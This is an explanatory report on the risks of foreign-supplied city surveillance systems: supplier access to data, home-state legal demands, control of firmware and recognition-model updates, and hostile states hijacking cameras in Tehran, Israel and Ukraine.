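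BES had first-hand knowledge of the installation, but it had a commercial interest in the claim. Today's General Counsel's *U.S. Tech Company Sues Huawei Over Pakistani Project* (2021) reports that BES also accused Huawei of stealing trade secrets and failing to pay for software, and that the dispute had been in the Pakistani courts for three years before BES sued in an American one. Press coverage from the time of the filing mentions no ruling, and a judge can end such a suit over jurisdiction or contract terms without deciding where the data went. The claim that Huawei extracted Lahore's data is therefore a detailed allegation by a participant, and Huawei has conceded only the existence of a copy.

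Nobody disputes that Huawei put Wi-Fi cards in Lahore's camera cabinets, the locked boxes near the cameras that hold their power supply and network equipment. Someone with the right password could connect to a card from the pavement, without opening the cabinet or passing through the command centre's firewall. The BBC reported in 2019 that the Punjab authority had told Huawei to remove the cards in 2017 because of the potential for misuse. Huawei said there had been a misunderstanding.

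Its explanation that the cards were for diagnostics is plausible, since a technician with a laptop can check a cabinet faster by radio than by unlocking it. The authority also told the BBC that Huawei had mentioned the cards in its bidding documents, although a source on the project called the mention obscure. A Wi-Fi card reaches perhaps a hundred metres, so the cards could not have sent footage to China by themselves. They were another point of control that the buyer had not properly understood when it signed the contract. There is no public evidence that anyone misused them.

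### Two breaches at the African Union

China paid for the headquarters of the African Union (AU) in Addis Ababa, and a Chinese state company built it. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night from its opening in 2012 until 2017. Anonymous sources inside the organisation told the newspaper that the AU's technicians had noticed a peak in network traffic between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were empty. The AU then bought its own servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure them.

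China's ambassador to the AU called the report absurd, and the head of the AU Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, called the allegations false. Huawei, which had supplied data-centre equipment for the building, said that any leak had not come from its technology. The AU's denial is weak evidence, because the organisation had good reasons not to quarrel with a government that had given it a headquarters. The allegation is specific and credible, but it is weaker than the Geedge evidence because it rests on anonymous testimony, with no public traffic logs for an independent engineer to examine.

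In December 2020 Reuters reported a second incident. An internal AU memo described how intruders had used a group of servers in the basement of an annex to copy video from security cameras in the organisation's offices, car parks, corridors and meeting rooms. The memo attributed the theft to Bronze President, a hacking group that security researchers link to China. China's mission to the AU told Reuters that the organisation had not mentioned any recent hack.

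The memo is good evidence that the theft happened, because the AU never meant to publish it. It is weaker evidence of who did it, because investigators identify attackers by comparing their tools and habits with those in earlier break-ins, and other groups can copy them. Nothing in Reuters' description of the memo involved a supplier. If the attribution is right, the incident shows that a home state may not need the supplier's help to get a customer's footage, and that replacing the supplier would not have protected the AU.

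### Zimbabwean faces for CloudWalk

Sometimes the buyer agrees to give the supplier the data. In 2018 CloudWalk, a face-recognition company in Guangzhou, signed an agreement with Zimbabwe's government for a national face-recognition programme. According to Chinese press reports, CloudWalk had trained its software mainly on East Asian faces, so it made more mistakes with darker skin, and images of Zimbabweans would help the company correct this.

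To train a recognition program, engineers show it many photographs, including several of each person. They adjust it until it produces similar face templates for pictures of the same person and different templates for different people. A program trained on few dark-skinned faces confuses dark-skinned people with one another more often. Training on Zimbabwean photographs could therefore make the system fairer to Zimbabweans and more valuable to CloudWalk in other African markets. It could also help the police find critics of the government.

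The 2018 reports describe an agreement to transfer the photographs, but they do not establish how many, if any, reached Guangzhou. Later accounts often treat the transfer as having happened. If it did, Zimbabwe could not fully reverse it by asking for the photographs back, because the adjustments the company made using them would remain in its software. The people photographed would also have had little say, because governments collect identity photographs for other purposes and citizens can rarely refuse.

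Chinese companies already had an exchange with police at home that gave them data to train their software on, and the Zimbabwean agreement extended it to a foreign government. Buyers who worry about espionage can miss that a supplier has a commercial reason to want ordinary people's data, even if no intelligence service is interested in them.

### What the home state can demand

A supplier with access to a customer's data may have to share it with its own government. Critics most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask organisations for necessary help. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations.

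Lawyers disagree about how to interpret these articles. In a 2018 declaration that Huawei submitted to the American telecommunications regulator, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese statute allows the government to order a manufacturer to install backdoors or listening devices. On this reading, the words "in accordance with the law" limit the duty to help, and Article 8 gives a company grounds to refuse.

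Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that their reading of the statutes was too narrow. Like Jili later, he thought that practice matters more than wording, because Chinese courts do not restrain the Communist Party or the security services in such matters. Even a clear legal right to refuse would be of little use to a company without an independent judge to enforce it.

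Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, took a position between these in 2024. He argued that Article 7 is vague and creates less of a specific power than Western commentators suppose. He also argued that the wording matters little in practice, because the state can pressure companies in other ways. Clarke and Daum disagree about the text but largely agree that a buyer should not rely on it for protection.

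Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty applies outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that it could extend to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, while Zhong Lun's lawyers argued that its territorial reach was narrower. The difference may matter little for a safe city system. If engineers in Shenzhen have remote maintenance accounts on a foreign police server, the Chinese state can make its request to them, and the server's location doesn't protect the buyer.

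China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 also obliges companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security bodies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those bodies, after an internal approval procedure, collect data for national security or criminal investigations. It also forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without the government's permission. If a Pakistani court wanted to examine the copy of Lahore's system in Suzhou, Huawei would need Beijing's consent before handing over the contents.

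American law also covers data stored abroad. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act of 2018. The act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

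The US Justice Department argued in 2019 that the CLOUD Act created no new jurisdiction over companies and restored the understanding that courts generally followed before the Microsoft case. The European Union's data protection authorities answered that an American warrant is not by itself a lawful reason to transfer personal data out of Europe, so a company may have to break one law to obey the other. The Act gives companies a special right to contest some orders that conflict with foreign law, but only for customers in countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain. A company whose customer is a Kenyan police force would have to rely on older, less certain legal arguments.

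American courts also interpret "control" differently in civil cases. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to the data, and others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. The second test covers more cases, because a supplier might have a working password but no contractual right to use it. Under either test, the Act would probably cover a company that stores a city's video in its cloud. A company that sold recorders to the police and has no further access to them would have nothing to produce. Encryption can have the same effect, since the Act does not require a company to decrypt data when only the customer has the key.

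The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations, but American intelligence agencies have had broader powers over foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let them order communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages without a separate warrant for each person. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down a data-sharing arrangement with the United States partly because of Section 702.

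In the United States, unlike in China, an independent judge approves a criminal warrant and the company can challenge it in open court, as Microsoft did. But the buying state has no say in either country's procedure, and it may never learn of the request, because both countries' laws allow the authorities to require secrecy. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that data from French public bodies would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, and added that no such transfer had ever happened.

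### Why the buyer often cannot tell

A police force can begin checking whether its supplier is copying data by watching the traffic that leaves its network. If the traffic is encrypted, the force can see the sender's and receiver's addresses, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. The Dahua camera that kept contacting an outside server could have been sending a picture or an error report, or checking for updates. Security engineers recommend encryption because it keeps thieves from reading the video, so a buyer who forbade it would be worse off.

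The amount of data is some guide to whether a supplier could copy it unnoticed, but mainly for video. If each of Lahore's 8,000 cameras produced four megabits a second, a plausible rate for a good picture, the whole system would produce about 350 terabytes a day. Nobody could copy all of that abroad unnoticed. Face templates, which an outsider could use to identify people, are far smaller and so much easier to copy without anyone noticing. A template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so a million of them fit into two gigabytes, and an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second could send them in under three minutes. The police watchlist would take a few seconds.

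Support sessions are even harder to judge, because the buyer has invited the supplier in. When the recognition software fails, an engineer abroad logs in, looks through the settings, runs a few searches to test the repair, and perhaps downloads a diagnostic file. The police can see that a session took place, but unless they record the screen or keep a detailed log, they can't tell whether the test searches used real names or whether the diagnostic file contained part of the database. Even without doing anything improper, the engineer may have left the customer's records on a server in the supplier's country.

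The obvious safeguard is a log of who opened which file and when. Many buyers either don't keep one or leave it to the people it is supposed to check. In Surat, the contractor that manages the accounts and databases could alter the records of its own work. Geedge seems to have gone further. According to Lantern, Geedge's sales and training materials for the system that matched Pakistani users to phone numbers included instructions for staff to hide the company's branding and the names of its internal servers from the customer's trainees. An official who doesn't know which company's servers to look for is unlikely to recognise them in a list of connections.

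The African Union's two incidents illustrate how much detection depends on the carelessness of whoever takes the data. In the first, according to *Le Monde*'s sources, the transfers went unnoticed for five years and were discovered because they happened at night. In 2020, intruders sent camera footage out during working hours, when it blended into the normal traffic, and the AU's technicians found it only after Japanese researchers warned them.

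## Who can change the software after it is installed?

A safe city system needs software updates for as long as it runs, because researchers keep finding flaws in the old version. An update can also change what the system does. New camera firmware could send a copy of the footage to another address, skip a particular number plate or shut the camera down on a chosen date. Someone who can install software can therefore usually read the data too, and can alter or disable the system.

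### One update, step by step

If Hikvision fixes a flaw in a camera that a city's police use, the fix still has to reach the camera. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes how such fixes should be delivered. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

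The maker's programmers write the new version and package it with a manifest, a short list of details such as which models it fits and its place in the sequence of versions. To sign the package, the maker's computer calculates a fingerprint, a number that would change if anyone altered a single character of the package, and combines it with a secret number called the private key to produce a signature. Every camera carries a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.

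A camera with an internet connection may periodically check the maker's cloud service for a new version, or the service may notify the camera. An engineer can also load the update package during a remote maintenance session. If the network has no outside connection, a technician can bring it in on a memory stick.

However the file arrives, the camera checks its signature with the camera's public key and confirms that the file fits its model and is newer than the installed version. Then it stores the new version and restarts, and a start-up program called the bootloader checks the signature again before running the new firmware. Hikvision, in *Firmware security risks and mitigation*, recommends building this last check into the chip. The factory writes the first start-up code and the public key into memory that nobody can overwrite, and each stage of the start-up checks the signature on the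 next.

In the scheme that Moran and colleagues describe, the maker cannot start an update on its own. It offers the new version to the organisation that runs the cameras from day to day, which decides when to install it. But they also expect connected devices to update automatically, without the user's involvement, and allow the maker to run the service that triggers updates. A buyer therefore has to find out which arrangement it has. On one Hikvision series, only a camera's administrator can start an update, according to *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22 Security Target* (Zhu, 2026), which the company prepared for a European security certificate.

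Signatures give less protection on the servers. Video management and recognition software run on ordinary computers, where an administrator can usually install any program, signed or not. Engineers with administrator accounts, like Geedge's staff in China or Surat's maintenance contractor, can change the software without the buyer's help. Lowering the alert threshold or editing the watchlist doesn't require a software update.

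### Who holds the signing key

A camera accepts any suitable firmware file with a valid signature, so one private key can sign files for every camera that carries the matching public key. The series that Zhu describes has more than 40 models but uses only two firmware files, one for models that read number plates and one for the rest. Signing two files would therefore be enough to change the software on all of these cameras, whatever country they are in.

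The maker holds the signing key, but a thief who copied it could also sign updates, and a government with power over the maker could demand a signature without obtaining the key. Attackers abused a maker's update system this way in 2018, when they sent owners of ASUS computers a tampered program signed with a valid ASUS certificate. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites this operation, called ShadowHammer, as a warning. The security company Kaspersky found the program on about 57,000 of its customers' machines, but it targeted only about 600 specific computers. An owner who tested it on any other machine would probably have seen nothing wrong.

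A signature shows who approved an update. It does not guarantee what the update does, as *CROSSCON* (2024), a paper on the security of connected devices, points out. The paper also notes that an update often bundles components from several developers. In a reply to the Lithuanian findings that IPVM published, Hikvision said that it buys third-party and open-source software around the world and builds it into its products. So the maker also signs code that it did not write, and may not know all of it well.

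The buyer usually cannot replace the maker's software with its own. According to Moran and colleagues, the maker typically decides which public keys a device trusts, and some makers keep full control of updates to their products. On a camera with the chip-level check that Hikvision recommends, firmware written by the city would not start. The city would also need the source code and the chip's technical documents, which makers seldom hand over. It could not return to an older version that it trusted either, because the recommended design rejects older versions to stop intruders from reinstalling one with a known flaw.

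Chen and colleagues compared update practices for 200 connected devices from 23 makers. Open-source firmware such as OpenWrt, used mainly on routers, let owners change almost anything but typically lacked automatic updates and protection against reinstalling older versions. Commercial makers such as Cisco, TP-Link and Huawei generally provided both but left owners little freedom. One argument for limiting that freedom is security. The researchers traced more than half of the update-related flaws made public between 2020 and 2024 to features for customising a device. One flaw they discovered themselves was in a popular camera that checked its owner's additions less strictly than its core software.

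Some resellers sold Hikvision cameras through unauthorised channels, with firmware that outsiders had modified. *Hikvision Cameras*, an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that the official update might return the interface of such a camera to its original state, presumably in Chinese in many cases. On other cameras the update would not install, which left their flaws unfixed.

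A large buyer, such as a city, could ask to share control of updates with the maker. The scheme of Moran and colleagues lets the maker delegate some of its rights over updates, so a contract could require cameras to install only software signed by both the maker and the city, and neither could change the software alone. The city would have to keep its key secret and safe for the life of the system, perhaps ten years. If it lost the key, it could no longer install fixes.

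### An isolated network keeps its old flaws

A simpler defence against remote change is to keep the cameras on a network with no internet connection, so that neither the maker's cloud service nor an engineer abroad can connect to them. The European certificate for the Hikvision series assumes such a network. Smithson (2026) reports for the Dutch certification company TrustCB, in *EUCC Certification Report Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22*, that a laboratory in Amsterdam found no exploitable vulnerabilities in a sample camera.

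The certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory evaluated, and the evaluation did not cover how Hikvision distributes repairs. If a city installs the next update, it is running software that the certificate does not cover, but if it refuses the update to keep the certified version, it also keeps every flaw that researchers find in it later. The files that Zhu lists under 5.9.22 appear to date from 27 February 2025, and the build that the laboratory tested under the same number appears to date from 13 May, so the version number may not be enough to identify the certified software.

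A flaw in older Hikvision cameras could let an intruder assume the identity of a legitimate user. CISA rated it 10 out of 10 for severity. The researcher who found it, known as Montecrypto, called it a backdoor, while Hikvision called it a vulnerability. Hikvision learned of the flaw in March 2017 and published repaired firmware for authorised cameras that month. In September, after reports of attacks, Hikvision (2017) reminded customers to install it.

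Attackers were still trying to exploit the Hikvision flaw eight years later. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Adds Hikvision Vulnerability KEV Catalog* (2026) lists reports of attempts in January and September 2025. On 5 March 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited flaws and ordered federal agencies to apply the maker's fix or, if there was none, stop using the cameras. According to Security Affairs' *Iran-linked hackers target IP cameras across Israel and Gulf states*, Iran-linked attackers also looked for the flaw in Middle Eastern cameras that spring, and the makers had already fixed every flaw on the attackers' list.

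The other flaw could give an intruder control of the device. A researcher called Watchful IP reported it in June 2021, according to Hikvision's *IMPORTANT PRODUCT FIRMWARE UPDATE*, a letter to the company's business partners. Hikvision's *SECURITY NOTIFICATION* (2021), published on 19 September, gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and listed the repaired versions. Hikvision therefore knew of the flaw three months before most customers did. Makers normally delay publication in this way because early disclosure would help attackers. But since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers to report new flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The Chinese government can therefore learn of a weakness in foreign customers' cameras before those customers do.

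The security company Cyfirma later examined 285,000 Hikvision devices reachable over the internet. SecurityWeek reported that more than 80,000 of them, or 28%, still lacked the 2021 repair. Security Affairs dates the sample to July 2022, ten months after Hikvision published the repair. The devices had all kinds of owners, so the count is weak evidence about police systems in particular. It also excludes isolated networks, where outsiders can't count the unrepaired cameras. The share of unrepaired cameras may well be higher on those networks, because each repair takes a deliberate effort.

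Most owners of connected devices are slow to update them, even when updating is easy. *CROSSCON* cites an analysis of more than a million devices whose firmware was on average 19 months old. Some of the delay is caution, because an update requires a restart and the wrong file can ruin a device. Hikvision warns owners of one recorder model that its standard firmware will "permanently damage your system". An official responsible for 8,000 working cameras has an understandable reason not to update them. Security support also ends eventually. Hikvision promises it for the certified series until June 2031, but a city that bought those cameras in 2026 may want to use them for longer.

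After that date, isolation is the main protection left, because every old flaw stays open to anyone who gets onto the network. Zhu's document assumes that attackers cannot connect a device to the cameras' local network. That is reasonable in an office building but harder to justify in a city with thousands of poles and roadside cabinets. In Lahore, the cabinets even contained Wi-Fi cards.

Police can reduce the problem by running their own update server inside the isolated network. Staff download each new version outside, carry it in, install it on a few cameras and watch them for a week or two before releasing it to the rest. The city then decides when its software changes, and technicians don't have to visit 8,000 poles. This requires a trained team and delays each update, leaving any flaw it fixes open while attackers may already know about it. The trial would catch an update that breaks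 cameras or contacts unfamiliar addresses, but would probably miss one that behaves differently only on a certain date or when a camera detects a certain face.

### A new recognition model can change who gets stopped

The supplier can replace the recognition model, the trained part of the software that computes face templates, without changing the rest of the program. The effect of such an update shows up in the alerts, but the update need not open any connection or disturb the picture, so the checks for a firmware update would not reveal much about it.

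Similarity scores from different models are not comparable. Two photographs of different people might score 0.62 under the old model and 0.68 under the new one. With the threshold at 0.65, only the new model produces a false alert, although nobody has changed the threshold.

Small changes to how strictly the software matches faces have large effects in a big city. Suppose the cameras check one million faces a day against a watchlist, and 100 of those faces belong to people on the list. At a strict setting, the software finds 90 of them and sends police 1,000 false alerts, a false alert rate of 0.1%. At a looser setting, it finds 98 and sends 10,000 false alerts, a rate of 1%. The looser setting finds eight more people but adds 9,000 false alerts, and the share of alerts that are correct falls from about one in twelve to less than one in a hundred.

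If an officer needs two minutes to compare the pictures after each alert, 1,000 wrong alerts a day take 33 hours of work and 10,000 take 333 hours, or more than 40 officers on eight-hour shifts. Few forces would assign that many, so officers would glance at the pictures, ignore most alerts or stop people without checking. Whoever sets the threshold largely decides how many people the police stop, even though an officer formally makes each decision to stop someone.

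The false alert rate also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, because each extra template is another chance of a false match. With 10,000 templates, a rate of 0.1% per passer-by means about one false match in ten million comparisons. If the police extend the list to 100,000 templates without changing the threshold, the rate rises to about 1%, and false alerts per million passers-by rise from about 1,000 to 10,000.

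A police force that controls its threshold and watchlist but lets the supplier replace the model has only part of the control it thinks it has. It can recover the rest by testing each new model on a recording of a crowd, with a watchlist of people who were certainly somewhere else that day, so that every alert is false. The recording has to be large. If 3,000 faces produce no alerts, the force can be 95% confident only that the false alert rate is below 0.1%. With 50,000 faces, it should expect about 50 alerts at a rate of 0.1% and about 100 at 0.2%, a difference that is easy to detect.

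The force should also count alerts separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide large differences between them. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the crowd and has a false alert rate of 0.55%, against 0.05% for everyone else. The overall rate is 0.1%, but 550 of the 1,000 people wrongly flagged each day come from the minority.

### What Oslo's buses revealed

The best model for a buyer's own test comes from Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region. In August 2025 it examined two of its electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain to find out what their manufacturers could access remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

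Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. The Chinese bus could receive software over the air, but the Dutch one could not. The Chinese bus's manufacturer, Yutong, also had access to the control system for its battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Specialists also found flaws in a Chinese update service that Yutong uses, and the service's operator has since repaired them.

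Yutong rejected the conclusion. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that updates concern comfort, displays and diagnostics but not control of the vehicle. Yutong could follow this approval procedure faithfully and still have the technical ability that Ruter described. Its claim about vehicle control is harder to reconcile with Ruter's finding on the battery and power supply. Nothing in the test suggests that Yutong ever stopped a bus.

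Ruter also found in its test that the bus had only one connection to the outside world, so the operator could easily cut it off. Bus-News reported that removing the SIM card was enough. For daily use, Ruter is instead adding a mechanism that delays signals to the bus so that its staff can look at an update before the bus receives it. It is also writing stricter security requirements into future purchases.

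A city could copy the method with a spare camera, a recorder and a copy of its video management software in a closed room. Testers would try to install an altered software file and an outdated one on the camera, and see whether it rejected both. They would also check whether it looked for updates by itself, and what stopped working when they cut the outside connection. The Lithuanian and RFE/RL tests covered some of these points for individual cameras, but not for a city's working network. A safe city system is harder to test than a bus because it may have several routes to the outside, including the telephone company's lines, the supplier's maintenance accounts and the technicians' laptops.

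### Has a supplier ever done it?

The lawsuit over Lahore, the Geedge files, the Trassir investigation and the laboratory tests of Hikvision and Dahua cameras did not establish that any supplier had used an update against a customer's surveillance system. The ShadowHammer attackers were outsiders who misused ASUS's name. The closest case among cameras is the Hikvision update that could undo a reseller's changes, apparently as a side effect of installing the standard software.

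Makers of other products have used updates against their customers' wishes for commercial reasons. In September 2016 many HP printers began refusing ink cartridges with rivals' chips because of firmware that HP had released months earlier. HP apologised for explaining it badly and offered a version without the restriction. Owners noticed because their printers stopped, but a camera that ignored one number plate would give no such sign, so the lack of known cases involving cameras is only mildly reassuring. A city that keeps a copy of every file it installs can at least have experts examine the files if it later suspects something.

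## Can outsiders take over the cameras?

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike near Pasteur Street in central Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had prepared for the strike partly by watching the area through Tehran's traffic cameras. If the report is right, a hostile state used the cameras for years without the consent of the government that owned them and, as far as anyone knows, without a supplier's help.

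### The cameras near Pasteur Street

*Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), a reprint in the Pakistani newspaper The News, gives the Financial Times account at length. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, and encrypted images from them went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Israeli software added details to a file on each guard, including his address, hours of duty, route to work and the official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call this a "pattern of life". Guards have to be where their employer is, so if the guards of several senior officials arrive at one compound on the same morning, the officials are probably meeting there.

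The cameras were one of hundreds of sources of information. On the day of the strike, the cameras and hacked mobile phone networks indicated that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead, but the CIA also had a human source, which the Financial Times's informants considered more concrete. Israel had also disrupted about a dozen phone masts near the compound so that anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy signal. The trade magazine Traffic Technology Today wrote that the cameras gave Israel all the information it needed to locate Khamenei, which goes well beyond the Financial Times account. Nobody has shown that the strike would have failed without the cameras.

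The Financial Times based its claim about the cameras on two unnamed people. The Associated Press later found two anonymous sources of its own (Kang and Mednick, 2026, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*). One was an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation, and the other had been briefed on it. Both described the camera that overlooked the parked cars, but only the second said that Israel had hacked almost all the traffic cameras. They may be the same people who spoke to the Financial Times, so the two reports may not be independent. Israeli officials also benefit if Iran's leaders distrust every camera they pass, and a story about cameras could draw attention away from an informer.

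Iranian officials had made similar claims before the strike, even though the claims embarrassed their own government. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel bombed a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and injured the president, Masoud Pezeshkian. In September Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of parliament's national security committee, blamed the city's surveillance network for revealing the location. "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel," he said.

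Two months later Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025) reported on an interview with Mehdi Abbasi, a member of Tehran's city council. The headline is stronger than his quoted words. Abbasi said that information could always be leaking abroad and that the city should prepare for the worst. Iran has published no technical findings, so the Tehran allegation, though detailed, credible and supported by people on both sides, still lacks evidence that an outside engineer could check.

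Tehran also had earlier warnings. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage from cameras in the city's Evin prison. In 2022 the People's Mujahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group, claimed to have temporarily taken over thousands of Tehran's surveillance cameras and dozens of municipal websites, according to SecurityWeek's *Exiled Iran Group Claims Tehran Hacking Attack*. State media acknowledged an attack on the municipality's computer system. These incidents make long-term access by Israel more plausible, though nothing published links them to such access.

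"Nearly all" the cameras probably means that Israel could look through almost any camera and kept the pictures it wanted, because all the video would be too much to copy abroad unnoticed. Neither news report settles this.

### Whose equipment was it?

No published account identifies the maker of the hacked cameras or the software that managed them. The city probably operated the cameras. *Iran Rapidly Expands Surveillance Camera Network Across Cities* (Mahamad, 2025) describes Tehran Municipality, rather than the police, as leading the capital's surveillance expansion through its own company. Several agencies can watch the feeds. Abbasi also said the municipality should have supervised the equipment better. Nobody has said publicly whether the intruders got in through the cameras, the network or the command centre.

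Several foreign companies have sold surveillance products to Iran:

- Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker under American sanctions, was the intended supplier in a €400 million purchase that the municipality sought in 2025. That purchase can't explain a breach that began years earlier.
- Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision continue to operate in Iran despite sanctions, according to The Algemeiner's *Chinese Cameras in Israel Could Be Exploited by Iran, Expert Warns* (2026).
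- NtechLab, a Russian company, makes FindFace, the face-recognition software that Iranian security agencies use. Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026), in *Eyes of Iran*, traced its sale through Iranian intermediaries in leaked contracts dating from 2019 onwards.
- Milestone, a Danish company, told German journalists that it had sold video management software to Iran until 2019, Iran International reported.
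- Bosch supplied about 8,000 cameras to Iranian distributors between 2016 and 2018 and none since 2019. It denied any part in traffic surveillance projects, according to Middle East Forum's *NGO Calls for Blacklist of Bosch after It Sells 8,000 Spy Cameras*.

Any of these products except the planned Tiandy purchase might have been somewhere in the network, but no published evidence places them there.

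### Iranian and Russian intruders

Iran has done much the same to Israel, mostly through cameras that belonged to separate owners. In June 2025, days after Iranian missiles hit high-rise buildings in Tel Aviv, a former Israeli cybersecurity official warned that Iranians were trying to connect to private cameras to see where the missiles had landed (Bloomberg Government, *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy*, 2025). The Financial Times reported that Iran had hacked street cameras in Jerusalem to see damage that Israeli censors kept off television. An attacker can use this footage to correct the aim of the next missile.

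Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, later gave more detail, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. He said Iran had accessed parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis, and a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot shortly before a ballistic missile hit the institute. His on-the-record account is better evidence than anonymous testimony, although he represents one side in the war. The timing does not prove that the camera guided the missile. The institute's location is public, so the camera was probably more useful for seeing the result of the strike.

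The attempts resumed with the next war. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, saw a sharp rise from 28 February 2026 in Iran-linked attempts on Hikvision and Dahua cameras in Israel, Lebanon, four Gulf states and Cyprus. Its data cover attempts, most of which may have failed. *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026), an article on the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, reports successful intrusions into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites.

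One victim was a poultry farmer in northern Israel, who noticed that the settings of the camera outside his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. The camera also showed Israeli security forces near the Lebanese border. The cyber directorate helped him secure it and point it elsewhere.

Russia has used cameras to track military aid to Ukraine. IC3's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint advisory from agencies in several countries, attributes the campaign to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. The unit looked for cameras at border crossings, railway stations and military sites. It also used municipal traffic cameras. Euromaidan Press' *Russians hacked border cameras to spy on Ukraine-bound aid* (2025) quotes the advisory as calling these "legitimate municipal services", so the unit may not have needed to break into them.

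The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, which helped to issue the warning, reported that the unit had targeted more than 10,000 cameras, 81% of them in Ukraine and the rest in Romania, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. Euromaidan Press made the stronger claim that the Russians had "accessed" roughly 10,000. The unit collected only still pictures and technical details of the cameras, but still pictures are enough to show that a train carrying armoured vehicles has arrived.

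After a large missile and drone attack on Kyiv on 2 January 2024, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russian hackers had also taken over surveillance cameras in the city to find targets and improve the accuracy of the missiles. The cameras were Hikvision's, according to IPVM's *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine*. The SBU's account is an allegation by a country under attack, and it does not establish how much the pictures helped.

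Hackers on Ukraine's side have done the same. In late 2022 a group called Team OneFist took over a camera on a tall building in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, turned it and zoomed in. They found an air base that Ukraine had not known about, and Ukrainian forces later attacked aircraft and air defences there, according to *養雞場攝影機監控軍隊動向？* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

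### Why a central network is worth more to an intruder

Unit 26165 had to search through thousands of separately owned cameras for the few that faced a useful railway line. In a safe city system, the buyer has already chosen the places worth watching, connected the cameras and stored the footage in one place. Anyone who gains a senior police user's access gets all of this.

The tools Iran uses to enforce the compulsory headscarf can also serve its adversaries. The authorities said that in three months of 2023 they had sent a million text messages about women seen driving without one and confiscated 2,000 cars, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. To send such a message, they need a picture of the car, its number plate and a register that links the plate to the owner's phone. An intruder with the same three things could follow a bodyguard's car from his home to Pasteur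 Street. It is unclear from the Financial Times account whether Israel took the guards' addresses from Iranian registers or worked them out from their movements.

Search software makes a city's cameras more useful to an intruder. Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it would take 30,000 people on eight-hour shifts. The need for so many people used to protect a city from intruders as well as from its own police. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, told the Associated Press that hackers once needed people to work out where a target was, and that AI now automates much of this. Intruders don't need the city's software, since they can run their own on the pictures they copy. Rules that make the police delete footage after a month would not stop an intruder who copies selected pictures every day.

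Traffic Technology Today argues that the mixture of makers and incompatible systems in many Western cities gives them some accidental protection, because an intruder who gets into one part can't automatically reach the rest. The magazine concedes that the same mixture makes security harder to improve. A central system has one team that can repair everything and watch for unusual network traffic, which is an advantage if the team does that work. Several years of undetected access suggest that Tehran's team did not, or that the stolen images looked like ordinary network traffic.

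Intruders can disrupt a connected system as well as watch through it. In 2023 attackers disrupted the traffic lights and public transport ticketing of Olsztyn, a Polish city that ran signals at nearly a hundred junctions from one centre. The transport authority had to unplug its servers to stop the attack from spreading. Nobody has established who was responsible.

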